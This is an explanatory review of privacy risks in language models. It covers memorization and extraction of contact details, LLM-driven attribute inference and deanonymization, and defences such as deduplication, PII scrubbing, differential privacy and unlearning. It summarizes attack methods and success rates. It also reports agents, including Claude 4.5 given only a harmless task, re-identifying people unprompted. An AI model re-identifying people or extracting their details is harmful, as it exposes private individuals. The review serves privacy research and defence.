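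The headline percentage uses a loose standard, counting any match of five or more words. In the tests on other authors, matches of five to nine words made up three quarters of the matched text, and matches of more than fifty words made up 5.6 percent. The results were still well above the level expected by chance, which was estimated by comparison with unrelated books. Memorization is clear in some individual cases, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where long matches from GPT-4o alone covered 69 percent of the book.

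The book experiments show that commercial models can store long texts and that post-training mostly hides them. A famous novel differs from a personal record, though, because copies and quotations of it may occur all over the web, while a private person's address may occur once. Liu and colleagues cite work by Borkar and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on data containing personal details similarly brought back memorized material.

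### Memorized, or merely predictable?

A model can also output a sentence from its training data without having memorized it. A chatbot will repeat a sentence when asked, whether or not the sentence was in the data, and a good model will often finish "The capital of France" correctly in a document it has never processed.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that a model's reproduction of training text proves memorization only if it happens more often than for comparable text that was not in the data. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. Prompted with 50 tokens, the model completed the next 10 exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the unseen ones, so prediction alone would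 account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token continuations the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent, so long matches are rarer but much stronger evidence of memorization.

They then applied the same idea to novels. To measure how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, they compared the novel with a later book by the same author that the model could not have been trained on. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the novel, but only 12.3 percent would come out within 100,000 queries. Much of the rest is extremely unlikely to appear. At *p* = 10^−21, the formula above gives about 3 × 10^21 queries for a 95 percent chance of success. At a thousand queries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe, so a model can hold traces of a text that no attacker will ever extract by querying it.

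Research on partial memorization also needs a baseline. Greedy decoding fails to reproduce a text if the model ranks a single token wrongly, so Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (in the privacy journal PoPETs, 2026), count how many tokens *k* in a continuation of length *n* are not the model's first choice. If the model misses one digit of a nine-digit identity number, the number looks safe in an ordinary test but has *k* = 1.

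Membership decoding is an attack that chooses each token by how much more probable it is under the target model than under a reference model, often a smaller one from the same family. It needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial services provide. It recovered some ten-token strings with one or two tokens wrong, and greedy decoding had failed to produce any of these strings. The attack therefore adds to the known risk. The finding that about 90 percent of training sequences are partially memorized is less convincing, since a model will also rank many tokens correctly in text it was never trained on.

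Membership inference has had the same problem. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested a popular benchmark with a classifier that read the texts and never queried the model. The classifier separated training from non-training documents with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the two groups were written at different times. On a fairer benchmark, none of the attacks based on sampled output did significantly better than such a classifier.

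### Email addresses and phone numbers

Several teams have measured leaks of contact details, mostly on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data and prompted the models with the text before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7 percent.

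Maricato ran a similar test on 500 documents, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number, and sampled 32 answers for each. Maricato also repeated each test with an unrelated prompt and counted only strings that appeared after the right prompt but not the unrelated one, to exclude addresses that the model outputs in any context. Pythia 6.9B leaked 21.3 percent of the email addresses and 9.5 percent of the phone numbers, or 16.6 percent overall. The 410-million-parameter version leaked 5.6 percent. Details in code and configuration files leaked about three times as often as those in prose (35.8 percent against 12.1 percent). A version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data leaked about as much.

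Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, and the largest returned 1.08 percent of email addresses and 0.23 percent of phone numbers. In most of those cases, the prompt contained clues. If the text mentions Jane Doe and her employer, a model can guess that her address begins with jane.doe, even if it has never encountered the address. For many of the phone numbers, the prompt included a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers set aside prompts that gave away much of the answer, the success rate fell to almost zero. Prompts that gave only a person's name produced the right email address in 0.06 percent of attempts.

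Maricato's control does not fully answer this objection. An unrelated prompt shows that the model does not produce jane.doe's address whatever the prompt, but it also removes the name the model could have used to guess the address. Some of the 21.3 percent may therefore be good guesses. The filter that Luo and colleagues used can instead exclude real memorization. It discards Jane Doe's address because her name appears in the prompt, even if the model has memorized the address.

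Testing a model without giving it any clues shows more clearly what it has memorized, at least for one set of people. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes sending 5,000 requests, each an email header with every field blank, to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model also trained on the Pile. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Pile's collection of emails from Enron, the collapsed US energy company. The researchers checked every address against the training data, because a model prompted for an email address will almost always produce something that looks like one. Enron addresses are an easy case because they presumably recur across many messages. By contrast, Luo and colleagues asked their models directly for lists of addresses and phone numbers and found very few real ones.

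Much of the disagreement probably comes from the training data. The Pile contains code and the Enron archive, where the same addresses recur, whereas the models Luo and colleagues tested learned from multilingual web pages. Model size doesn't explain why Luo and colleagues got the lower rate, since they tested the larger model. The number of samples can't be the whole reason either, because Subramani and colleagues found 13.6 percent with a single greedy attempt.

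All three teams found that larger models leaked more. It is less clear whether this holds for today's models. Pythia 6.9B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 43 per parameter, while the larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on about 20 per parameter, so the newer model has more capacity per token. But better filtering and post-training may reduce leakage. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on most commercial models because they do not know what was in the training data.

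### When a company fine-tunes on its own records

The risk is more direct when an organization fine-tunes a model on customer messages or case files, because the dataset is small and the same people appear in it repeatedly. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each one appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attacker had the text just before each address or number.

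Leaks were rare for secrets that appeared once or twice and then rose steeply, but the number of appearances at which they rose varied widely between models, so no single number is safe for all of them. Llama 3.2 1B returned 16.4 percent of the secrets that appeared 5 times, 64.4 percent at 10 and 94.7 percent at 20. Gemma 2 2B reached 88.1 percent at 10. Gemma 3 1B stayed close to zero until 10 and reached 61.7 percent only at 50. VaultGemma, which was pretrained with differential privacy, reached 45.8 percent at 50.

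Each group contained different secrets, so some might have been easier to memorize. To check this, the researchers retrained Gemma 2 with the same 50 secrets at each repetition count. The model reproduced none of them when they appeared once, 36 percent at 5 appearances, 90 percent at 10 and 98 percent at 50.

The set-up probably favours the attacker. Training went through the data three times, so even a secret listed once was used three times, and one of the tasks taught the models to pick out personal details and print them. The models were also small. The researchers tried to predict which secrets would come out using three common scores for memorization and membership, but the best reached only 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. So anyone auditing a model to find out whether a customer's number can leak has to try to extract it.

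Results for another type of model agree. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested LLaDA-8B, which fills in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. After fine-tuning on the Enron emails, the model exactly restored 40.5 percent of email addresses, up from 1.4 percent, and 28.9 percent of phone numbers, up from 0.3 percent. These figures are for a worst case, in which the attacker had the whole message except the personal detail.

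### Health records

None of these percentages should be applied to medical or financial data. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), which measures leaks of emails, phone numbers and Twitter handles, warns against doing so. Contact details have a fixed format and often recur in signatures and page footers, while a diagnosis may appear only once, in a sentence that could describe thousands of patients.

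Memorization is hard to recognize in medical models, because a model that continues "diabetes, hypertension" with a common drug may be repeating one person's file or applying ordinary medical knowledge. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes tests to tell the two apart in models trained on sequences of medical codes, and treats the risk as depending on how much the attacker already knows about the patient. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) notes that studies of language models trained on patient notes have found leaks, but most of them gave the attacker the beginning of the note, which few outsiders would have.

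According to Maricato's summary, *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that a membership attack on a medical classifier can do hardly better than chance on average while a minority of patients remain highly exposed, and that this minority grows with the size of the model. A hospital that reports a low average risk has therefore not shown that every patient is safe.

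## How models infer private facts that nobody gave them

Extraction can return only what was in the training data, but a model can also infer a private fact from text that someone shows it later, even if the person concerned never appeared in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pseudonymous commenter who complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 concluded that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where this unusual turn is common, although the commenter had not named the city. The model could infer this because other people had written about Melbourne's traffic.

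Researchers call it attribute inference when a model infers a characteristic, such as age or income, and re-identification when it infers the name behind a supposedly anonymous record. Attribute inference often leads to re-identification, because each inferred characteristic rules out some of the people the record could belong to.

### How ordinary clues single out one person

An attacker gathers everything a pseudonymous account has posted, and a model extracts clues to its owner's identity. The attacker then matches the clues against a set of candidates, such as the members of a professional network or anyone a search engine can find. Finally, the model checks the best candidate against the original posts and rejects the match if the details conflict.

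Suppose a forum user mentions a late tram, a night shift on a children's ward, a fortieth birthday and a beehive. The tram line runs in only one city, which has 500,000 adults. The shares below are invented.

| Clue | Share of remaining adults who fit | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | | 500,000 |
| Works as a nurse | 1 in 100 | 5,000 |
| Works nights on a children's ward | 1 in 20 | 250 |
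| Turned 40 this year | 1 in 50 | 5 |
| Keeps bees | 1 in 100 | 0.05 |

By chance alone, we would expect only 0.05 such people in the city. The writer is one, so the probability that anyone else fits is about 5 percent. If the local beekeepers' newsletter thanks a member who works at the children's hospital, the attacker can link that member's name to everything else the account has posted, perhaps about debts or a divorce.

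The multiplication assumes that the clues are unrelated, but real clues are often related. If an attack applies the clues as strict filters, a single false one, such as a made-up age, eliminates the right person, so a good attack weighs all the clues together.

### Location, age and income from forum posts

Staab and colleagues tested how well models do the extraction step. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016, and spent about 112 hours labelling eight attributes by hand. The labellers could see which forum each comment came from and use search engines for the hard cases, while the models got only the comments.

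GPT-4's first guess about a commenter's personal details matched the human label 85.5 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 86.2 percent for location, 78.3 percent for age and 62.5 percent for income, though there were only 40 income labels. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. They also checked whether GPT-4 had memorized the comments and found no memorized text beyond a few common links and quotations.

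These scores measure agreement with human readers, because the researchers did not have the users' own answers. They also cover only the attributes that the readers felt fairly sure about. The experiment therefore shows that a model can cheaply replace a careful reader, but not how much it could infer about a typical user.

Removing obvious details from text only partly prevented such inferences. After a commercial tool deleted the places, ages, organizations and dates it detected, GPT-4 still inferred the writer's location correctly about 55 percent of the time, partly from regional slang. Accuracy still varies by attribute. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), 80 percent of chatbots' inferences about users' interests received high scores, compared with 45 percent of those about family composition.

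### Linking pseudonymous accounts to names

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (large language models), automated the whole attack. They tested it on 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum, so the correct matches were known. They removed links, names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then tried to match each LinkedIn profile to the right account among about 89,000.

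A model summarized each account, and software converted the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each LinkedIn profile, one model chose the most likely match from the 100 accounts with the closest embeddings. A stronger model then checked the choice and gave it a confidence score, so that the attacker could ignore doubtful matches.

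Precision is the share of claimed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people whom the attack correctly matches. At 99 percent precision, the attack's recall was 45.1 percent. Recall was 4.4 percent with embeddings alone and 0.1 percent with a method adapted from an older attack on Netflix ratings, so most of the gain came from having models compare the shortlisted accounts.

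People who revealed more were easier to find. In a second test, the researchers separated the posts that 9,781 Reddit users had made in a large film forum from those they had made in several smaller ones, then tried to match the two sets using only opinions about films. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a third test, they split users' comments by date, with a year's gap between the two sets, and matched about a third of the users at 99 percent precision.

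Real attacks would probably find fewer people, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who links their account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide. The main tests also guaranteed that every person sought was among the candidates. Without that guarantee,

precision = *πT* ÷ (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of people sought who are among the candidates. *T* and *W* are the rates at which the attack matches those people correctly and wrongly, and *F* is the rate at which it claims a match for someone who isn't among the candidates. If *T* is 45 percent and *W* and *F* are both 0.5 percent, precision is 99 percent when everyone sought is among the candidates but 47 percent when only one person in a hundred is. Rare targets cause the same problem in membership inference.

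An attacker can reduce false matches by accepting only the most certain matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one in 10,000 users had a match, their method would still find 9 percent of those matches, and 90 percent of the matches it accepted would be correct. That would require no more than about one false match per million people without a counterpart. They tested only 5,000 such people, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

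An AI agent with web access correctly named 67 percent of 338 Hacker News users from descriptions of them. Of the names it gave, 90 percent were correct, and each attempt cost $1 to $4.

### Interviews with the names removed

Anthropic has published 1,250 anonymized interviews about how people use AI at work. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to re-identify the people in all of them and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 matches from a similar attack. The true number could be higher, because the researchers counted only people whose identity they could confirm from public evidence.

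Wen and Li therefore wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of cases. An unusual amount of information about these people was public, so the higher figure better reflects the risk for someone with a public career, while the 3.4 percent is a better guide to an ordinary set of interviews.

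Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, named 15 to 28 percent of the people without any web search. The model infers a profile from the interview and then recalls a person who fits it from what it memorized in training. Blocking web search would therefore not stop the attack.

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had identified the interviewee. Masking names and other entities with Presidio, the tool used in the CommonPool audit, reduced average accuracy only from 75.1 to 62.0 percent, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3 percent of the interviews. Replacing identifying details with false ones cut accuracy to 34.2 percent, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Telling the model not to identify anyone worked best, reducing accuracy to 21.6 percent, but in 37 percent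 of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search. Someone running a downloaded model can also omit the instruction.

Re-identification can happen without anyone intending it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymized source and a second source with overlapping details. When asked only for a harmless analysis, Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

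Location traces and AI prompts can also reveal a person's identity. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) describes AI agents that named the person behind 72 percent of the location traces that could be linked to one individual, at an average of 17 minutes and $2.24 per attempt. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tests whether an AI company could recognize users who send their prompts through an anonymizing service. The attack linked at least one conversation to its author for 50 to 75 percent of users in a set of coding chats, but only about 10 percent in a set of general ones. It also wrongly accepted 10 percent of false pairings, so false matches would far outnumber correct ones on a service with millions of users.

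### Whether privacy research has the wrong target

In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong threats. They defined five types of privacy incident and used GPT-4.1 to classify by type 1,322 AI privacy papers from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025.

| Type of incident | What happens | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
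| Training data leakage | A model outputs memorized text | 48.4% |
| Direct chat leakage | A breach, court order or obscure policy exposes conversations | 43.6% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | An agent passes on chats or documents it can read | 2.0% |
| Attribute inference | A model works out a characteristic from text or photos | 5.8% |
| Attribute aggregation | A model with web search collects scattered facts about someone | 0.2% |

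In one example of aggregation, a ChatGPT research query found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

Mireshghallah and Li consider the leakage of pretraining text overrated, particularly for text that appeared fewer than four times, but accept that fine-tuning creates a real risk. They add that many papers on chat leakage concern techniques such as computing on encrypted data, which often require too much computation to use in practice. Their count shows where researchers publish but doesn't measure how many people each type of incident has harmed, so their claim that attention is misplaced rests on their judgment of the threats. The 2026 re-identification experiments support that judgment, at least on how cheap the attacks have become.

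Extraction is arguably still the risk most easily tied to a developer's conduct. The developer chose the training data, could have removed duplicates and could have tested the model before release. If the model outputs someone's address, the text can be compared with its source. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) accept that this evidence makes extraction easy to classify legally, whereas attribute inference is hard to separate from a model's general ability. In a re-identification attack, someone other than the developer usually supplies the text and asks the question. The developer would also struggle to block the attack, because its individual steps look like ordinary summarizing, searching and ranking.

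*LLMs Are Not Databases*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, limits its analysis to reproduced text because this kind of memorization "maps most directly onto what law can regulate". It argues that such reproduction is rare and that US privacy law generally penalizes disclosing or misusing information, whatever a model's parameters contain. In the EU, developers may be responsible before a model discloses anything. According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), a model that has memorized personal data may itself count as personal data, which would make those who handle it answerable for processing it.

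The reply is convincing about proof and blame, but it does not show that inference does less harm. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor whose country's law lets them withhold an old diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot with a memory feature about the diagnosis, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. No one has extracted or leaked a record, and each step may be lawful. Developers also play a part in such cases, since they decide whether a product has memory or web search and which requests it refuses.

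### Why consent and deletion protect poorly

A model infers a private fact about someone by combining a few facts about that person with a pattern learned from many others. Consent and deletion let people control data about themselves, but not the pattern.

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014) uses the term "tyranny of the minority" for the way a few people's willingness to disclose something exposes everyone who resembles them. Its example is the US retailer Target, which looked for signs of pregnancy in the purchases of customers who had joined its baby registry. Target could then look for the same signs in the purchases of customers who had told it nothing.

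Suppose 1,000 customers reveal that they are pregnant, and 300 of them have started buying unscented lotion. If one of the 1,000 withdraws consent and the shop deletes their record, the share buying the lotion stays within a tenth of a percentage point of 30 percent. The shop can still use the pattern to assess that customer's next purchase.

Other people's data can also reveal facts about a person. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, showed that a social network could use its members' email contacts to predict which non-members knew each other. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes research that reconstructed much of a person's movements from a small set of friends' location records.

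Deleting old posts gives an attacker fewer clues, as the film test suggests, unless someone has already copied the posts. Opting out of training helps much less. Even if the Melbourne commenter had kept all their posts out of GPT-4's training data, the model would still have learned from other people's writing that drivers make hook turns in Melbourne.

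## Differential privacy, data removal and unlearning

Developers can address memorization by cleaning the data before training, limiting the effect of any single example during training, or altering the finished model or filtering its output afterwards. Cleaning takes few resources, and nearly all developers do it. Limiting the effect of each example is the only approach that caps in advance how much a model can reveal about one piece of data, but developers rarely use it for large models because it makes them perform worse.

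### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated text far more readily, so deleting the repeats is an obvious first step. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on each of three datasets: C4, C4 without near-identical documents, and C4 without repeated passages. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the models trained on deduplicated text produced a tenth as much memorized text when they wrote without a prompt. They still completed passages from the duplicated part of C4 correctly more often than other passages, which suggests that some copies had survived.

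Software that looks for exact repeats misses copies with a few changed words. *Merlin* (2026) cites work by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye in which such near-copies added about 0.8 times as much memorization as exact ones. Two programs can also do the same job with different code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) looked at Python functions that a 32-billion-parameter model had reproduced in substance but not word for word. On average, these functions had fewer than one near-identical copy in the training data but 83 counterparts with a similar meaning, compared with 14 for the comparison functions.

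Personal details can also recur in documents that aren't duplicates. If forty different emails have the same phone number in their signatures, a deduplication tool will keep all forty. This may be why, in Maricato's test, the version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data leaked contact details about as often as the ordinary one.

### Finding personal details

The alternative is to search the text for personal details and mask them. The fastest tools use patterns, such as "digits, an @ sign and a domain name". *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) planted nine details in each of 100 documents and compared four designs. Patterns caught 800 of the 900 details, including the name of each document's main subject, which the software had in advance. They missed all 100 names of other people, such as a referee called Greta Fontaine, because names have no fixed format. Presidio, which adds a language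 model trained to recognize names, caught all 900 details.

Presidio also took 38 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.2 for patterns. If a web page took as long as one of these documents, a single machine would need about five days to run patterns over the 2.14 billion pages of Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, and about two and a half years to run Presidio. Developers have many machines, but the difference helps explain why patterns remain attractive.

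The perfect score does not hold on messier text. In *Hardening x402* (2026), a similar tool found only 55 percent of the names in payment records, mostly because so many were inside web addresses. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) scrubbed two datasets before fine-tuning. The software found every email address but only about half to 60 percent of locations, and it also masked some harmless text. Such results are hard to compare because each team uses its own documents and list of what counts as personal. *PIIBench* (2026), an attempt at a common test, maps more than 80 labels from earlier datasets onto 48 types.

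Most of these tools look for identifiers, not sensitive facts such as an illness or a religion. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) found little research on detecting such facts across a whole training dataset. Dolma 3, the training data for a recent open model, was filtered with language models, which may remove a sensitive fact when it appears next to an identifier.

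### What differential privacy promises

Cleaning works only on what the software recognizes. Differential privacy treats every example as potentially private, so nobody has to find the sensitive ones. A training procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

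The probabilities come from randomness in training, so the same data can produce different models. *S* could be, for example, all the models that complete "Jane Doe's number is" with her real number. The formula limits how much more likely that outcome can become when Jane's record is in the data. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and ε = 0 would mean that her record had no effect. The term δ (delta) allows for rare outcomes that break the limit, and developers set it close to zero.

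Suppose ε = 2 and δ is negligible. An attacker who has the finished model wants to know whether Jane's record was in the data, and starts out 50 percent sure, which is odds of 1 to 1. Whatever the attacker observes can be at most e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely with her record as without it. The odds can therefore rise to 7.39 to 1 at most, and

7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1) ≈ 0.88

so the attacker can become at most 88 percent sure. One who starts at 1 percent can reach about 7 percent. These are ceilings for a perfect attacker, and real attacks usually get nowhere near them.

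The same ε that caps an attacker's confidence at 88 percent limits extraction much more strictly. If a model trained without Jane's record would print her phone number by chance once in a million attempts, a model trained with it will do so at most about 7.4 times in a million. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the attacker who began at 50 percent confidence could in principle reach 99.97 percent.

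*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two properties that make the definition practical. First, nothing done later with the model, including fine-tuning it on other data, can weaken the guarantee for the original data. Second, when a developer analyses the same data repeatedly, the developer can calculate how the privacy losses accumulate.

Differential privacy limits how much a model can differ when trained with or without one person's record. It therefore doesn't prevent inferences about that person based on other people's data. For example, a privately trained model can still learn that someone who mentions hook turns may live in Melbourne.

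### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The usual method is a modified form of gradient descent, called DP-SGD. At each step the computer does the following:

1. It picks a random batch of examples and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
2. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit down to that limit, which is called clipping.
3. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise, scaled to the limit, before updating the parameters.
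4. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and training stops when the total reaches the chosen ε.

For example, a model with one parameter might be trained on a batch of four examples whose gradients are −16, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.8, with a clipping limit of 1. Clipping turns −16 into −1 and leaves the others alone, so the sum is −1.6 instead of −16.6. Leaving out the first example would have changed the original sum by 16, but it changes the clipped sum by only 1. Adding noise with a typical size of 0.6 then makes that change hard to detect.

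In a batch of four, however, the noise also hides much of what the examples have in common. The noise doesn't grow with the batch, but a pattern shared by half a million examples adds up, so private training needs enormous batches. It learns what many examples share and mostly loses what only one contains. This is intended for phone numbers, but it is a drawback for the useful rare examples that Feldman described.

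### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. It was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as the company's earlier Gemma 2 models. Its differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, describes training for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's chips, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences. The model therefore processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data, compared with the usual rule of thumb of 20 billion tokens for a model this size.

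The Google team ran the usual extraction test on about a million training passages, and VaultGemma completed none of them, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some. The cost shows in the benchmark scores, in percent:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
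| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe this as the quality of non-private models from about five years earlier. The trivia score falls the most, which is expected if private training discards facts that appear in few sequences.

A model that has not learned a fact may also make one up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write Wikipedia articles from their titles and used software to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5 percent of the claims from the privately trained VaultGemma and 50.4 percent of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although its training ended before those articles were written. The software agreed only loosely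 with human judges, but the judges also found more unsupported claims from a privately fine-tuned model than from an ordinary one.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a very weak guarantee, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. They tested only five facts at each frequency, and the thresholds surely depend on the size of the dataset, since VaultGemma learned plenty of common facts at ε = 2. But the small experiment is probably more relevant than VaultGemma to a hospital fine-tuning on a few thousand notes.

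No larger model pretrained this way seems to have appeared since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but its example of private pretraining is still VaultGemma. Google was still presenting VaultGemma as the production-scale case in June 2026, when *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) covered fine-tuning on company data. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many parameters as VaultGemma.

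Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private pretraining and already works for narrow jobs such as completing a company's code. But it protects only the fine-tuning data, and the model keeps whatever it memorized in pretraining. Private pretraining, in turn, doesn't protect data added later. When Noor, Lyu and Jiang fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, it leaked contact details from the new data.

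### Why protecting a sequence is weaker than protecting a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time. Long documents fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. According to Sinha and McKenna, the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

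The protection weakens quickly as a person's details appear in more sequences. Removing two sequences is like removing one and then another, so the factor e^ε applies twice. With ε = 2, an attacker who starts at 50 percent certainty could reach up to 98 percent about a person whose details fill two sequences, and up to 99.995 percent if they fill five. These are again worst cases, but the guarantee is no longer useful for someone mentioned on dozens of pages.

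User-level privacy fixes this by letting *D* and *D′* differ in everything one person contributed. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues for it because record-level protection is weakest for the people who contribute the most data. The developer must be able to identify which data came from each person, which is possible for chat logs or emails sorted by account but hardly possible for web data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, recommends user-level protection wherever possible but says that private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs data from tens of thousands of people.

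Even then, "one person's data" usually means what that person wrote. If each email belongs to its sender, a friend's message about your divorce counts as your friend's data. If ten friends mention it, their messages count as ten people's data, and the guarantee for each friend does not extend to you.

### Retraining without the data

If a model was trained on data that should be removed, the developer can delete that data and train a new model from the start. The new model never processes the deleted records, so they cannot influence its parameters. This is called exact retraining, and researchers judge other removal methods against it.

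Retraining a model from scratch to remove someone's data takes as much computation as the original training. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a small model by current standards, which took about 1.7 million hours of graphics-processor time to train, or 194 years on a single processor. Developers could collect removal requests and retrain for many people at once, but each person would then wait longer.

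Some designs reduce the work by, for instance, training separate models on separate slices of the data and retraining only the model whose slice changed. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer must plan for this before training begins, so existing models cannot benefit. Other methods adjust the trained model's parameters and come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that the theory behind these methods mostly covers simple models and that its limits are largely unknown.

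Perfect retraining can even harm the people who stay in the dataset. Suppose a union publishes the median of its members' salaries and recalculates it exactly after every deletion. Someone who has joined under several false names, with invented low salaries, can withdraw them one at a time, making the median rise through the real salaries and reveal them. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some specially constructed tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data from any system that behaves as retraining would. Nobody has shown such an attack on a language model.

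### Unlearning, and how the knowledge returns

Because retraining is expensive, most unlearning research on language models focuses on shortcuts. The developer starts with the finished model, a forget set (the material to remove) and usually a retain set (material the model should still handle well). The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses training by changing the parameters to increase the loss on the forget set. Ordinary training on the retain set limits the damage to everything else. Other methods train the model to prefer different answers, or attach random labels to the forget set. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that such shortcuts can be more than 100,000 times cheaper than retraining, but they have no formal guarantee.

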